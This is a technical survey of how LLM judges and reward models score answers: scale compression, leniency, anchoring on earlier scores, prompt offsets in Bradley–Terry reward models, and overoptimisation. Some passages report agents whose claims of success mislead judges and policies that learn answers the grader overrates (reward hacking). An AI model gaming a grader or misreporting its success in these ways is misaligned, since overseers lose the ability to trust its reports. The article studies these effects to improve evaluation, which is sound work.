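| 0.2 | 3.24 | 3.64 | 4.04 |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | 3.40 | 4.40 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 3.08 | 4.88 |

If the true average quality is 3.0, the grader in the middle row gives an average of 3.4. In general, the inflation is (1 − λ) times the gap between μ and the true average. Weak evidence is enough to compress the scores, but it inflates them only if the grader expects quality to be higher than it is. If the grader expects it to be lower, the scores will be too severe.

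This model describes the scores, and a grader's scores can fit it even if the grader does no such calculation. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (2025), which tested language models on estimating lengths, locations, distances and durations, gives some independent reason to take the model seriously. Llama 4 Maverick's estimates of line length leaned towards the middle of the range, as people's do, and a model of a rater who combines evidence with expectation fitted those estimates.

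The formula also helps interpret the earlier test for real compression, the slope of human scores on the grader's scores. A grader that uses the best λ has a slope of exactly 1, so a slope above 1 means the grader hedges more than its evidence warrants.

### Wrong answers that pass

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI judges accept bad work. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, and each model then judged the feedback from all fourteen. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models as valid or invalid. Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid feedback.

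Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge could miss most of the invalid feedback and still look accurate. A judge that recognises 96% of the valid feedback and catches 25% of the invalid is right 90.7% of the time, but a program that always answered "valid" would be right 92.5% of the time. The judge would mark 94.4% of the feedback as valid, about two points too high. If half the feedback were invalid, it would mark 85.5% as valid, which is 35.5 points too high. The inflation grows as the work gets worse, which is what the formula predicts for a fixed expectation.

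Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also accepted the least valid feedback, 83.8%. Signal detection theory, which comes from the study of perception, separates a judge's ability to tell good work from bad from its willingness to accept work in general. The measure of ability is

d′ = z(share of good work accepted) + z(share of bad work rejected)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For Gemini 2.5 Pro d′ is about 1.1, and for a judge with rates of 96% and 25% it is also about 1.1. Gemini was stricter, but by this measure no better at telling valid feedback from invalid.

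Expectation has the same effect in the formula. With μ at 3.8, λ at 0.5 and a pass mark of 3, an answer fails only if the grader's impression of it is below 2.2. A higher μ lowers that threshold for good and bad answers alike, but it doesn't improve d′, which rises only if the impression gets less noisy.

An experiment with images comes close to changing only the expectation. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, showed 14 judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. On average, the judges answered only 52% of the questions correctly themselves. They rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers and 23.3% of the right ones. When a plausible explanation accompanied the same answers, those figures fell to 29.7% and 12.6%. The judges became clearly more willing to accept answers, while their average d′ hardly changed. Overall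 accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so an evaluator who checked only accuracy would probably have missed the change.

The explanation had to support the answer. When Cai and colleagues attached reasoning from a different question, all 14 judges became more likely to reject the answer. Explanations written with deliberate persuasion techniques worked no better on average than plain ones. But two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

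Judges of software agents have a similar problem when they read the agent's own report. In *OSReward* (2026), judges decided whether agents had completed tasks on a computer. They wrongly accepted three runs for every one they wrongly rejected, and for the strongest judges the ratio was still about two to one. The judges relied far more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, so they tended to miss a failure when the agent ended by claiming success.

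Some judges err the other way. *OSReward* found a smaller group, including GPT-5.2, that caught more failures but also rejected more successes. An early study, *Judging the Judges* (2024), assumed that a judge gives the right verdict some of the time and otherwise answers "correct" with a fixed probability. It estimated that probability at 0.99 for Llama 2 70B and 0.87 for Mistral 7B, but at only 0.19 for JudgeLM 7B. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges classify responses, the leniency rate on one group of items ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. (The responses came from another Google model, so favouritism may have contributed to Gemini's rate.)

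### Better evidence separates good work from bad

If weak evidence causes compression, giving the judge better evidence should widen the gap between good and bad answers. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* tested this with four small open models as judges. Without the solution, they gave correct answers an average of 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32, a gap of 1.59 points. When they could see the solution, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, a gap of 3.30 points. If the true qualities were 5 and 1, λ rose from 0.40 to 0.83.

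The formula does less well on inflation, which should have shrunk as λ rose, but the midpoint between the two averages went up slightly, from 3.12 to 3.25. Some of the wrong answers may have deserved more than a 1, which would explain part of this. The size of the gain is also hard to generalise, because the correct answers in this test were the benchmark's own solutions, and a judge that could see the solution only had to notice that the two texts matched.

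*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested a more realistic case. Three judges decided whether 1,100 claims were supported, with or without the document each claim was supposed to rest on. Their accuracy, averaged over supported and unsupported claims so that 50% is chance, was 57% to 59% without the document and 78% to 80% with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest but was hardly more accurate without the document, because even a stronger model can't find a contradiction with a text it hasn't seen.

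Long documents helped the judge less, with a gain of only about one percentage point, perhaps because it couldn't use so much text. In another test, a judge given only the 11% of the source most relevant to the answer found 98% as many errors as it did with the whole source.

The same study shows most clearly that a judge with weak evidence is not always generous. When the judge checked sentences from news summaries without the article, it flagged 93% of the sentences with errors but also 80% of the error-free ones. With the article, it flagged 84% and 31%. The prompt listed the kinds of error to look for, which may have led the judge to expect errors. Counting a sentence as flagged if the judge reported an error in any of three runs probably also added false alarms.

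Two other studies fit the idea that a judge weighs evidence against expectation. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gave safety judges new information about the context in which a reply would appear. Most verdicts stayed the same, and those that changed tended to be on topics that are rarer in a large web corpus, where the judges presumably had less prior information. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found compressed scores on subjective rubrics, but on a more objective one, judges agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with each other.

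### Clock drawings and learners' essays

Central tendency has been clearest in medicine. Doctors screen for cognitive impairment by asking a patient to draw a clock and scoring the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* had commercial models score 597 such drawings, about 100 at each level. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. But 92% of its scores were within one point of the human score, so the problem didn't show up in a common measure of agreement.

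When the correct score is at the end of a scale, any error has to point inwards, so any imperfect rater would show some of this pattern. GPT-5 erred towards the centre in 34.0% of its scores, compared with 25.6% for a vision model trained on such drawings. GPT-5's scores also rose less steeply with the human scores than the trained model's did, but the slopes differed by only 0.05.

In the paper's own counts, GPT-5 gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings that deserved one and to 26 of those that deserved a 4, so it could hardly tell the two groups apart. This suggests that, at the top of the scale, the paper is wrong to argue that GPT-5 could distinguish the levels because it sometimes gave a 5. At the bottom, GPT-5 gave a 0 to about 34 of the drawings that deserved one and to only 2 that deserved a 1, so it could recognise many of the worst drawings but set too high a bar for calling a drawing unrecognisable.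 Weak evidence could explain the overlap at the top, but the result at the bottom looks more like a misplaced threshold.

Adding thirty scored drawings to the prompt, five for each level, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. The share of correct 5s rose from 22% to 52%, but the share of correct 0s rose only from 35% to 41%. Removing the medical language from the prompt, in case it was making the model cautious, lowered the share of correct 5s to 5%. The paper suggests that models learned to avoid extremes from human preferences during alignment training, but it doesn't test this.

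Essay judges also compress the scale, but many of them grade harshly. In Sunkavalli's audit, the judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points too high on average and the strongest fifth 216 points too low, on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Noise in the human marks produces some of this pattern.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, which reported slopes of 0.29 to 0.44, examined possible causes. The slopes come from 258 essays by learners of English in grades 8 to 12, scored for six traits on a five-level scale. Of the human labels, 36% were at level 4 or 5, but none of the five main graders gave more than 4.2% of its scores at those levels. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored about half a level below the raters' averages, and the other four graders scored about a full level below. The gap was wider for strong essays than for weak ones.

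The paper's tentative explanation is a *population norm*. The grammar rubric separates levels with words such as "many", "some" and "minimal" errors. Trained raters had learned how many errors count as "some" in learners' essays. A grader with only the rubric, which describes level 5 as native-like, may instead apply the standards of ordinary adult prose. Adding one level to every score raised Gemini's exact agreement with the labels from 30% to 60%, compared with 51% between the two human raters. It left the slopes almost unchanged, so the compression remained.

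Ratings of chat replies support the same conclusion. The graders used an identical description of an engaging reply on two sets of conversations. Four graders scored 0.7 to 1.0 levels too low on the set where people gave the top level to 59% of replies, but at most 0.3 levels too low on the set where people gave it to 35%. People may have judged each reply against the others in its set. However, a general reluctance among the graders to give the top level would produce the same result.

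The strongest evidence against the population norm comes from Decider, a Perplexity classifier. Given the same descriptions and no example essays, it matched the labels exactly 51% of the time, about as often as a human rater. Nothing in its disclosed training data explains this result.

The shrinkage formula doesn't fit the essay scores well either. Jev, another classifier in the study, had a slope of 0.37 and a rank correlation with the raters of about 0.48. Squaring the correlation and dividing by the slope gives roughly 0.6 for the reverse slope, that of the raters' scores against Jev's. A grader making the best guess would have a reverse slope of 1, so Jev's scores varied more than their accuracy justified. Much of Jev's flat slope comes from putting essays in the wrong order, which changing the range of its scores wouldn't fix.

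### When the judge can see an earlier score

Software that revises a text until it passes often keeps the previous score in the grading prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested the effect on eight judges with 20 fixed texts of fair to good quality. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an earlier score, drawn at random from 0 to just under the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight judges then gave lower scores. Scores fell by an average of 0.71 points out of 5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for two of the Llama models. The pass rate fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1.

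In a closer analysis of GPT-4.1, the presence of the note affected ratings much more than the exact earlier score did. A judge that treated the score as evidence should have lowered its ratings much more for a 1 than for a 3.9. GPT-4.1 seems to have reacted mainly to being told that the text had failed before. The note also gave an attempt number, so the score may not account for the whole effect. The experiment didn't test earlier scores above the pass mark, which might raise ratings.

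Neither asking the judge to reason first nor telling it to ignore the note reduced the effect. On a classification task from industry, a wrong earlier label caused judges to abandon 10% of their correct verdicts. A simple precaution is to keep old scores out of the prompt. Other agents' opinions can also bias scores, but less predictably. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Mistral 7B rated answers higher when shown other agents giving the right answer and lower when shown them giving a wrong one, while GPT-4o and three other judges did the opposite.

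### Reference answers, clearer levels and separate criteria

A reference answer helps most when a question has one right answer. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) had five models mark answers to school and textbook physics questions. Giving the models the official solution reduced the average error of all five. Claude's fell from 12.0% of the available marks to 6.5%. When the researchers supplied a false solution instead, the models gave some correct answers almost no marks.

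An incomplete reference does similar harm. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges compared 624 answers with reference answers. They wrongly accepted 5, and they wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references left out other correct answers. Using references almost eliminated leniency but made the judges too severe. An evaluator can therefore trust a match with the reference much more than a mismatch.

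For open-ended work, giving a judge a reference can be worse than giving it none. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge of news summaries a good human summary along with the article, the share of correct sentences it flagged as wrong rose from 31% to 70%. Many summaries of an article are acceptable, and the judge apparently treated departures from this one as errors. In such cases it is better to show the judge the source instead of a reference.

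If there is no reference answer, the judge can answer the question itself before grading. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this helps judges catch wrong answers when their own answer is right. When their own answer is wrong, they penalise correct answers for disagreeing with it. Judges need help most on hard questions, but the method is least useful there because their own answers are more often wrong.

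Clearer descriptions of the levels mainly help with misplaced thresholds. In the essay study, the five main graders matched the labels best on cohesion, whose levels mention things a reader can point to, such as transitional phrases. The three LLM judges and Jev agreed exactly with the labels on 36% to 45% of the cohesion scores, but on at most 19% of the grammar scores. The study covered only six traits, so other differences between cohesion and grammar could explain the gap. More detail can also change how strict a judge is without making it more accurate. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, the leniency rate fell from 81% with the shortest prompt to 52% with a long one that included examples, while accuracy stayed about the same.

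Splitting a grade into separate criteria gives the judge smaller questions, some of which it can check. It also stops a good impression on one criterion from affecting the scores on the others, which is known as the halo effect. But the judge's expectation still affects its answer to each question. The rubric study tested three LLM judges, giving them either one criterion at a time or the whole rubric. On six of its seven sets of graded work, all three were too severe on average either way.

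### Side-by-side comparison

Comparing two answers directly removes the expectation from the result. If the grader has the same μ and λ for both answers, the difference between its two estimates is λ(e₁ − e₂), whose sign depends only on which answer made the better impression. Compression does no harm either, because the grader picks a winner and doesn't have to round two close estimates to the same number. This fits Landesberg's finding that GPT-5 tied far fewer answers when it compared them directly.

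The cancellation fails when one answer is easier to check than the other. Suppose the grader expects a 3.8. An answer of quality 3.5 that it can check well, with λ at 0.9, gets an average estimate of 3.53. An answer of quality 3.0 that it can hardly check, with λ at 0.2, gets 3.64. The worse answer wins because its estimate stays closer to the 3.8 the grader expected. A persuasive explanation attached to only one answer could also tip the comparison, by raising the grader's expectation for that answer. Showing the grader the source or a sound reference is therefore still worthwhile in a comparison.

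Comparing answers also introduces a bias towards one position in the prompt. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) swapped the order of the answers and found that a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, changed 32% of its verdicts. MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger judge, still changed 14.7%. Judging every pair in both orders exposes these cases but doubles the number of judgments.

A comparison also can't show whether either answer is good enough. A judge can correctly pick the better of two pieces of feedback for a student even when both are invalid. Jain and colleagues make the same point about leaderboards built from pairwise votes, which rank models without showing how often their output is valid. A pass mark or a safety limit needs an absolute score, so an evaluator who must enforce one can't avoid the problem of expectation by switching to pairs.

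## Why reward model scores cannot be compared across prompts

A reward model trained on paired comparisons gives scores that have no meaning on their own, but developers often treat them as absolute grades.

Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋, the loss is

L = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋))

averaged over all training pairs. Now add a prompt offset c(x) to the score of every answer, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Then

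r′(x, y₊) − r′(x, y₋) = r(x, y₊) + c(x) − r(x, y₋) − c(x) = r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)

and the loss stays the same for every pair, whatever c(x) is.

Suppose a reward model gives two answers to one prompt scores of 2.0 and 1.0, and two answers to another prompt scores of 7.0 and 6.0. For each pair, it predicts a 73% chance that the higher-scoring answer wins, and the loss is 0.31 if it does. The lower-scoring answer to the second prompt scores 4 points more than the higher-scoring answer to the first, but nothing in the training data shows which of the two is better. A model that scored the second pair −3.0 and −4.0 would fit the data equally well.

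In *Rufus-Air*, a paper on training an open language model at Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, to score the preferred and rejected answers in three public datasets. Preferred and rejected answers averaged 17.1 and 12.1 in the first dataset, 9.6 and 3.0 in the second, and −4.2 and −8.4 in the third. The average rejected answer in the first dataset therefore scored higher than the average preferred answer in the second. Chang and colleagues warn against ranking the datasets by these scores because the scores have no common zero. Some of the gap may reflect real differences in quality, but we can't tell how much from the scores.

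### What sets the unit

The data do constrain the size of a gap between scores. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the Bradley–Terry formula from a simple model in which each annotator perceives an answer's quality plus a personal bias and picks the answer that seems better. If the difference between the annotator's biases on the two answers follows a standard logistic distribution, the choices follow the formula exactly. The amount of disagreement among annotators therefore sets the unit of the scale.

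Sun and colleagues model an annotator's skill by multiplying the true quality difference between two answers by an ability β. For a difference of 1, annotators with β = 3 pick the better answer 95% of the time, and a reward model fitted to their choices learns a gap of 3. With β = 0.5, they pick it 62% of the time, and the model learns a gap of 0.5. Scores from reward models trained on different annotators can therefore be in different units. The unit can also vary within one model, for example if people agree more about mathematics than about poetry.

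Disagreement also keeps the gaps between scores finite. Training a reward model is logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out, and logistic regression has no finite solution when the data are perfectly separable. In a typical preference dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison, so a large enough network can put every training pair in the right order. Once it has, doubling all the scores always lowers the loss. The loss is 0.31 for a gap of 1, 0.13 for a gap of 2 and 0.00005 for a gap of 10, but it never reaches zero.

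In practice, training stops before the gaps between scores grow very large, so their size depends partly on how long training ran. A gap of 5 should mean that the higher-scoring answer has a 99% chance of winning, but on new answers the true chance may be much lower. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step before using reward scores as probabilities, for example to decide which requests a safety filter blocks.

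### Where the offsets come from

The loss does not depend on c(x). An untrained network already gives each prompt some default score, and training changes that score only indirectly, through weights shared across prompts. This can give the offsets some meaning. A model that has learned to score factual errors low will probably give low scores to all the answers to a prompt if all of them are wrong. But if it has learned to score long answers high, it may also give higher scores on prompts that invite long answers, whether or not those answers are good.

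*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how much of the variance in scores comes from differences between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a public set of answers with human ratings, the between-prompt share was 34% to 64% for six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and about zero for the human ratings. On HelpSteer, an older set, the share was 45% to 65% for all eighteen graders tested and 26% for humans.

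Not all of this difference is error. HelpSteer has one rating per answer, and correcting for the noise in those ratings raises the human share to between 32% and 55%, depending on how reliable the raters were. In HelpSteer2, raters scored the answers to a prompt in sequence and may have graded them against each other, which would hide real differences between prompts. Some prompts are also harder than others, so the quality of their answers does differ. On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, all six answers passed on 218 of 541 prompts and all six failed on 54.

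Prompt length seems to cause some of the unwarranted offset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split 356 single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts into a shorter and a longer half. All 17 graders in this test gave lower scores on the longer prompts, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, while the human ratings hardly differed. For 10 of the 17, the drop was clearly larger than in the human ratings. Two splits by topic had less effect, moving the average by less than 0.15 standard deviations. Adjusting for answer length lowered the between-prompt share by at most 5 percentage points for the six main models.

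Another test replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." The six models' scores still clustered by original prompt, with shares of 44% to 59%, so much of the clustering comes from similarities among the answers. But on HelpSteer, the correlation between the models' average score for a prompt and the average human rating fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. The models apparently need the original prompt to identify which prompts have good answers.

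### Pass marks, filters and averages

A prompt's offset doesn't affect best-of-n selection within that prompt, because it shifts every candidate's score by the same amount. Two systems' average scores can also be compared if both answer the same prompts, since both averages include the same offsets.

If the systems answer different prompts, the offsets no longer cancel. In the example above, a system that answered only the second prompt would outscore one that answered only the first by 5 points, even if the two were equally good. In 20 random assignments, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski gave each of five language models one of four mixes of prompts. They ranked the models by average reward and compared this ranking with the one from having every model answer all the prompts. The two rankings differed in 0 to 12 of the 20 assignments, depending on the reward model. Sampling fewer prompts could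 cause some of these differences even without offsets.

A pass mark of 5 would accept both answers to the second prompt, including the loser, and neither answer to the first. Developers have the same problem when they filter training data by keeping the highest-scoring answers from a pool. The two highest-scoring answers of these four are both answers to the second prompt.

A pass mark set on one dataset may also pass a different share of answers on another. For each of six reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a mark that passed 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer. These marks passed 26% to 35% of the answers in the other half, but 46% to 60% of the answers in HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. The answers that passed on HelpSteer2 had average human ratings close to those that passed on HelpSteer, so the extra passes may have been deserved. Still, a developer who used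 one of those five marks to keep the best 30% of HelpSteer2 answers would have kept far more.

### Choosing the best answers from a whole pool

The main Poolwise test measures how much offsets matter for filtering. It pools four answers to each of 378 HelpSteer prompts, keeps the 454 answers (30%) with the highest scores, and averages their human helpfulness ratings, which range from 0 to 4. Random selection would give an average of 2.83, and selecting by the human ratings would give 3.73.

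Modrzejewski and Radzikowski then removed each prompt's general level by *centring* the scores:

centred score = r(x, y) − average of r(x, z) over reference answers z to the same prompt

Two small language models wrote the twelve reference answers for each prompt. Centring removes any offset c(x) exactly without changing the order of answers to the same prompt. If the offsets were pure noise, centring should have improved the selection.

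| Grader | Trained on | Variance between prompts, HelpSteer | Variance between prompts, HelpSteer2 | Rating of kept answers | Change after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | Pairs | 56% | 53% | 3.27 | −0.33 |
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | Pairs | 65% | 45% | 3.24 | −0.26 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Pairs | 61% | 64% | 3.20 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM 8B | Ratings | 49% | 51% | 3.33 | −0.13 |
| URM 8B | Ratings | 58% | 34% | 3.28 | −0.15 |
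| DPA Mistral 7B | Ratings | 45% | 57% | 3.30 | −0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | LLM judge | 60% | 46% | 3.23 | −0.10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | LLM judge | 55% | 50% | 3.26 | −0.22 |

Centring made the selection worse for all eight graders. For the first Skywork model, it replaced half of the kept answers. The removed answers had an average rating of 3.31 and their replacements 2.65, which accounts for the whole drop in average rating (0.5 × 0.66 = 0.33). When a prompt has good candidate answers, its reference answers tend to score well too, so centring penalises those candidates. Raw scores therefore contain useful information about which prompts have good answers, although the Bradley–Terry loss does not train models to provide it.

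Centring also made results worse on IFEval, where the share of kept answers that followed all their instructions fell by 6 to 11 percentage points across the six reward models. On news summaries, it lowered quality for five of the six, though the interval for one of those five included zero.

Raw scores are still unreliable for comparing answers to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculated how well answers could be selected if each model kept its ranking within prompts but an ideal rule decided how many answers to take from each prompt. The ideal rule would remove about nine-tenths of the shortfall from perfect selection. This figure is too high because the rule uses the ratings, including their noise, but it shows that most of the mistakes come from comparing answers to different prompts.

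The models trained on ratings did slightly better than those trained on pairs, but ArmoRM and DPA had HelpSteer ratings in their training data. A fairer comparison used the same 0.6-billion-parameter network and the same answers, with training on either ratings or pairs. On HelpSteer, differences between prompts accounted for 60% to 76% of the variance in scores after Bradley–Terry training on pairs, compared with 42% to 48% after training on ratings.

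It is unclear whether better selection leads to better models. The researchers trained one model on data selected using raw scores and another on data selected using centred scores, and detected no difference between the two models.

### Fixing the zero point in training

A simple way to choose the offsets is to penalise scores far from zero by adding a term to the loss:

L + λ(r(x, y₊)² + r(x, y₋)²)

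The sum of the two squares equals ½[r(x, y₊) + r(x, y₋)]² + ½[r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)]². The first term pulls the midpoint of each pair to zero, so both pairs in the example would move towards 0.5 and −0.5. The second term stops the gaps from growing without limit. With λ = 0.01, the loss for a pair that the model always orders correctly is lowest at a gap of about 3.4.

The penalty assumes that the average pair is equally good on every prompt, so it would remove the information that raw scores carry about prompts, much as centring each prompt's scores does. In Poolwise, subtracting the average score of a prompt's other candidates lowered the rating of the kept answers by 0.14 to 0.21 points, so a strong penalty might do similar harm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes *reward centring* as subtracting a running mean. This avoids the problem if the mean covers all prompts,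 but it moves every prompt's scores by the same amount and leaves the offsets between prompts in place.

Training on absolute ratings sets the level directly. If people gave the answers to a prompt ratings h, the usual loss is the average of (r − h)², which splits into two parts:

average of (r − h)² = error in the differences within the prompt + (average r − average h)²

Adding c(x) changes the second part, so the data now determine the offset. To test whether this helps, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained otherwise identical models with the correct average ratings, with the averages shuffled between prompts, and without the second part. On 1,123 new prompts, using the larger of two network sizes, the answers kept by the model with correct averages had an average rating of 3.35, compared with 3.23 for each of the other two. The model trained without the second part was the best at ranking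 answers to the same prompt, with 76.1% of pairs correct compared with 75.3% for the model with correct averages. Someone choosing a reward model by its accuracy within prompts would therefore have picked the wrong one for filtering.

In a separate experiment on HelpSteer2 pairs, the kept answers averaged 3.22 with correct ratings, 3.16 without averages and 3.04 with the Bradley–Terry loss. Neither of the last two methods fixes the offsets, yet their results differ by 0.12 points, so missing averages explain only about a third of Bradley–Terry's 0.18-point disadvantage. Differences in the training settings may explain some of the rest. Rating-based training assumes that people apply the same standard to every prompt, which is doubtful if they grade answers against each other.

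### Comparing answers to different prompts

Annotators could also compare answers to two different prompts. The probability that they prefer the first answer is then σ(r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)), and the offsets c(x₁) and c(x₂) no longer cancel unless they are equal. If enough comparisons link the prompts, the scores are determined up to a single constant shared by all prompts.

Sun and colleagues give another reason to have annotators compare answers to different prompts. Two answers that one model writes to the same prompt are often about equally good, so annotators often mislabel which is better. Under one set of assumptions, they would label only 67.5% of such pairs correctly. Answers to different prompts usually differ more in quality, and doubling the spread of quality raises the share of correct labels to 77.8%.

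In experiments with six language models and two datasets, reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs picked better answers in best-of-n selection than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The benefit was large when the answers to each prompt were similar and mostly disappeared when they were diverse. But the annotator was another reward model with simulated errors, and people may find it much harder to judge whether a poem answers its prompt better than a proof answers a different one. If the simulated annotator has prompt offsets of its own, the models trained on its labels learn them too. Best-of-n selection also compares answers only within a prompt, so these experiments don't show that the scores became comparable across prompts.

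### Ranks within a prompt

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, replace each score with the share of ordinary answers to the same prompt that it beats:

C(x, y) = (1/K) × (number of reference answers that y outscores + half the number it ties with)

They call this the calibrated reward and estimate it using K = 100 reference answers from the model before training. With 100 answers, there is a 95% probability that the estimates for all answers to a prompt are within 0.14 of the true share. Any change to a prompt's scores that preserves their order leaves C unchanged, so using C removes differences in unit as well as offset.

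Balashankar and colleagues tested how far ordinary scores are from such ranks. They took ten random prompts from a dataset of helpfulness comparisons, scored 100 answers to each, and plotted the scores against the ranks. For a perfectly calibrated model in their sense, the points would lie on the diagonal. On most prompts the points were far from the diagonal, and the distance varied from prompt to prompt, so the same score can correspond to different ranks on different prompts. Ten prompts is a small sample, and the result doesn't show that the predicted preferences are wrong, because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't require scores to match ranks.

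For helpfulness and harmlessness, training on the ranks gave a better trade-off between win rate and distance from the original model than earlier methods did. The trade-off was about the same for summaries. A larger reward model judged which answers won, and it agreed with human preferences only 76% to 78% of the time. Normalising rewards within a group of answers, as some training algorithms do, performed about as well as training on the ranks.

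Ranks are comparable across prompts only if a typical answer is equally good on every prompt. If all the reference answers to a hard question are wrong, an answer that is slightly less wrong can still get a score near 1. Ranks suit training, where the aim is to improve on the model's usual answer to each prompt, but they can't be used to set a pass mark for quality.

### A probability for each grade

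*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a language model to give each answer a probability for every grade from 1 to 9. The chance that the preferred answer gets the higher grade is

P = Σₛ p₊(s) × [p₋(1) + … + p₋(s − 1)]

where p₊ and p₋ are the grade probabilities for the preferred and the rejected answer. For example, if the preferred answer is equally likely to get a 7 or an 8, and the rejected one a 6 or a 7, then P = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. Unlike the ordinal models described earlier, this one has no thresholds to estimate, because the model assigns the probabilities directly.

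Restricting grades to 1–9 stops scores from growing without limit but doesn't determine their level. Moving both answers in the example up one grade still gives 0.75. A second stage sets the level. Annotators label answers as bad, normal or good, and training then favours grades 1–3 for bad answers, 4–6 for normal ones and 7–9 for good ones. This assumes that the labels mean the same thing on every prompt, but three broad categories are easier to apply consistently than exact ratings.

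A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points more accurate when trained with the ordinal loss than with the Bradley–Terry loss. Adding the quality labels hardly changed average accuracy across four benchmarks, but it made the grades more meaningful. Experts picked 100 good and 100 bad answers. The model trained without the labels generally graded the good answers above 5 and the bad ones below 5. Adding the labels moved most good answers to 7–9 and most bad ones to 1–3.

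The labels also reduced the *calibration error*, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, from 10.6% to 5.2%. Before any of this training, the Qwen model's error was 26.7%. The paper doesn't report the calibration error of a Bradley–Terry model, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the ordinal loss.

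## What happens to scores when a model is trained on them

When a developer trains a policy on a grader's scores, the average score nearly always goes up. Revising the grader can also raise scores, but if the grader stays the same, the rise has three possible causes. The answers may have improved. The policy may have moved towards answers that the grader overrates, such as needlessly long ones; researchers call this *reward hacking* or *overoptimisation*. Or the procedure may have selected answers whose scores were much too high because of error, which is called *selection error*.

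### Selecting on luck

Suppose four answers all have a true quality of 6, and a judge independently scores each one a point too high or a point too low, with equal chances. Scores average 6. The highest score is 7 unless the judge scores all four too low, which happens one time in 16, so the highest score averages 6.875. Picking the top-scoring answer therefore raises the average score by almost a point without improving quality.

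Usually the answers also differ in quality, so the winner is both better and luckier than average. In the table, true quality and the grader's error are each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The last column adds a grader flaw that gives one answer in 1,000 an extra 20 points, whatever its quality.

| Answers to choose from | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Winner's true quality with the rare flaw |
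|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.97 |

Without the flaw, half of the winner's score is luck no matter how many answers there are. This selection error inflates the score, but choosing from more answers never lowers the winner's true quality. The flaw hardly matters among 10 answers because an affected answer rarely turns up. Among 1,000 answers, at least one affected answer turns up 63% of the time and wins, so choosing from more answers gives a worse result.

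The effect on training depends on whether the grader repeats its errors. Part of an LLM judge's error changes from run to run, so scoring the winning answer again removes that part of the inflation. In training, such errors push the policy in random directions and don't keep its average score up. A reward model usually makes the same error each time it scores an answer. If similar answers share the error, the policy can learn to produce them, and selection error turns into overrating. To detect this, a developer needs human graders or another grader with different errors.

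### The rise and fall of true quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) reports the best-known early measurements of overoptimisation. Human ratings were too expensive to collect throughout, so a fixed "gold-standard" reward model stood in for human raters. The researchers trained a second reward model, the *proxy*, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised against the proxy using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning. The gold model's score for the resulting answers rose at first and then fell, while the gap between it and the proxy's score kept growing.

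They measured optimisation by how far the policy had moved from the original model. The usual measure is the *KL divergence*, which is 0 when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. With d as its square root, the formula for reinforcement learning is

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in the gold score, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.72 and falls back to zero when d is 7.39.

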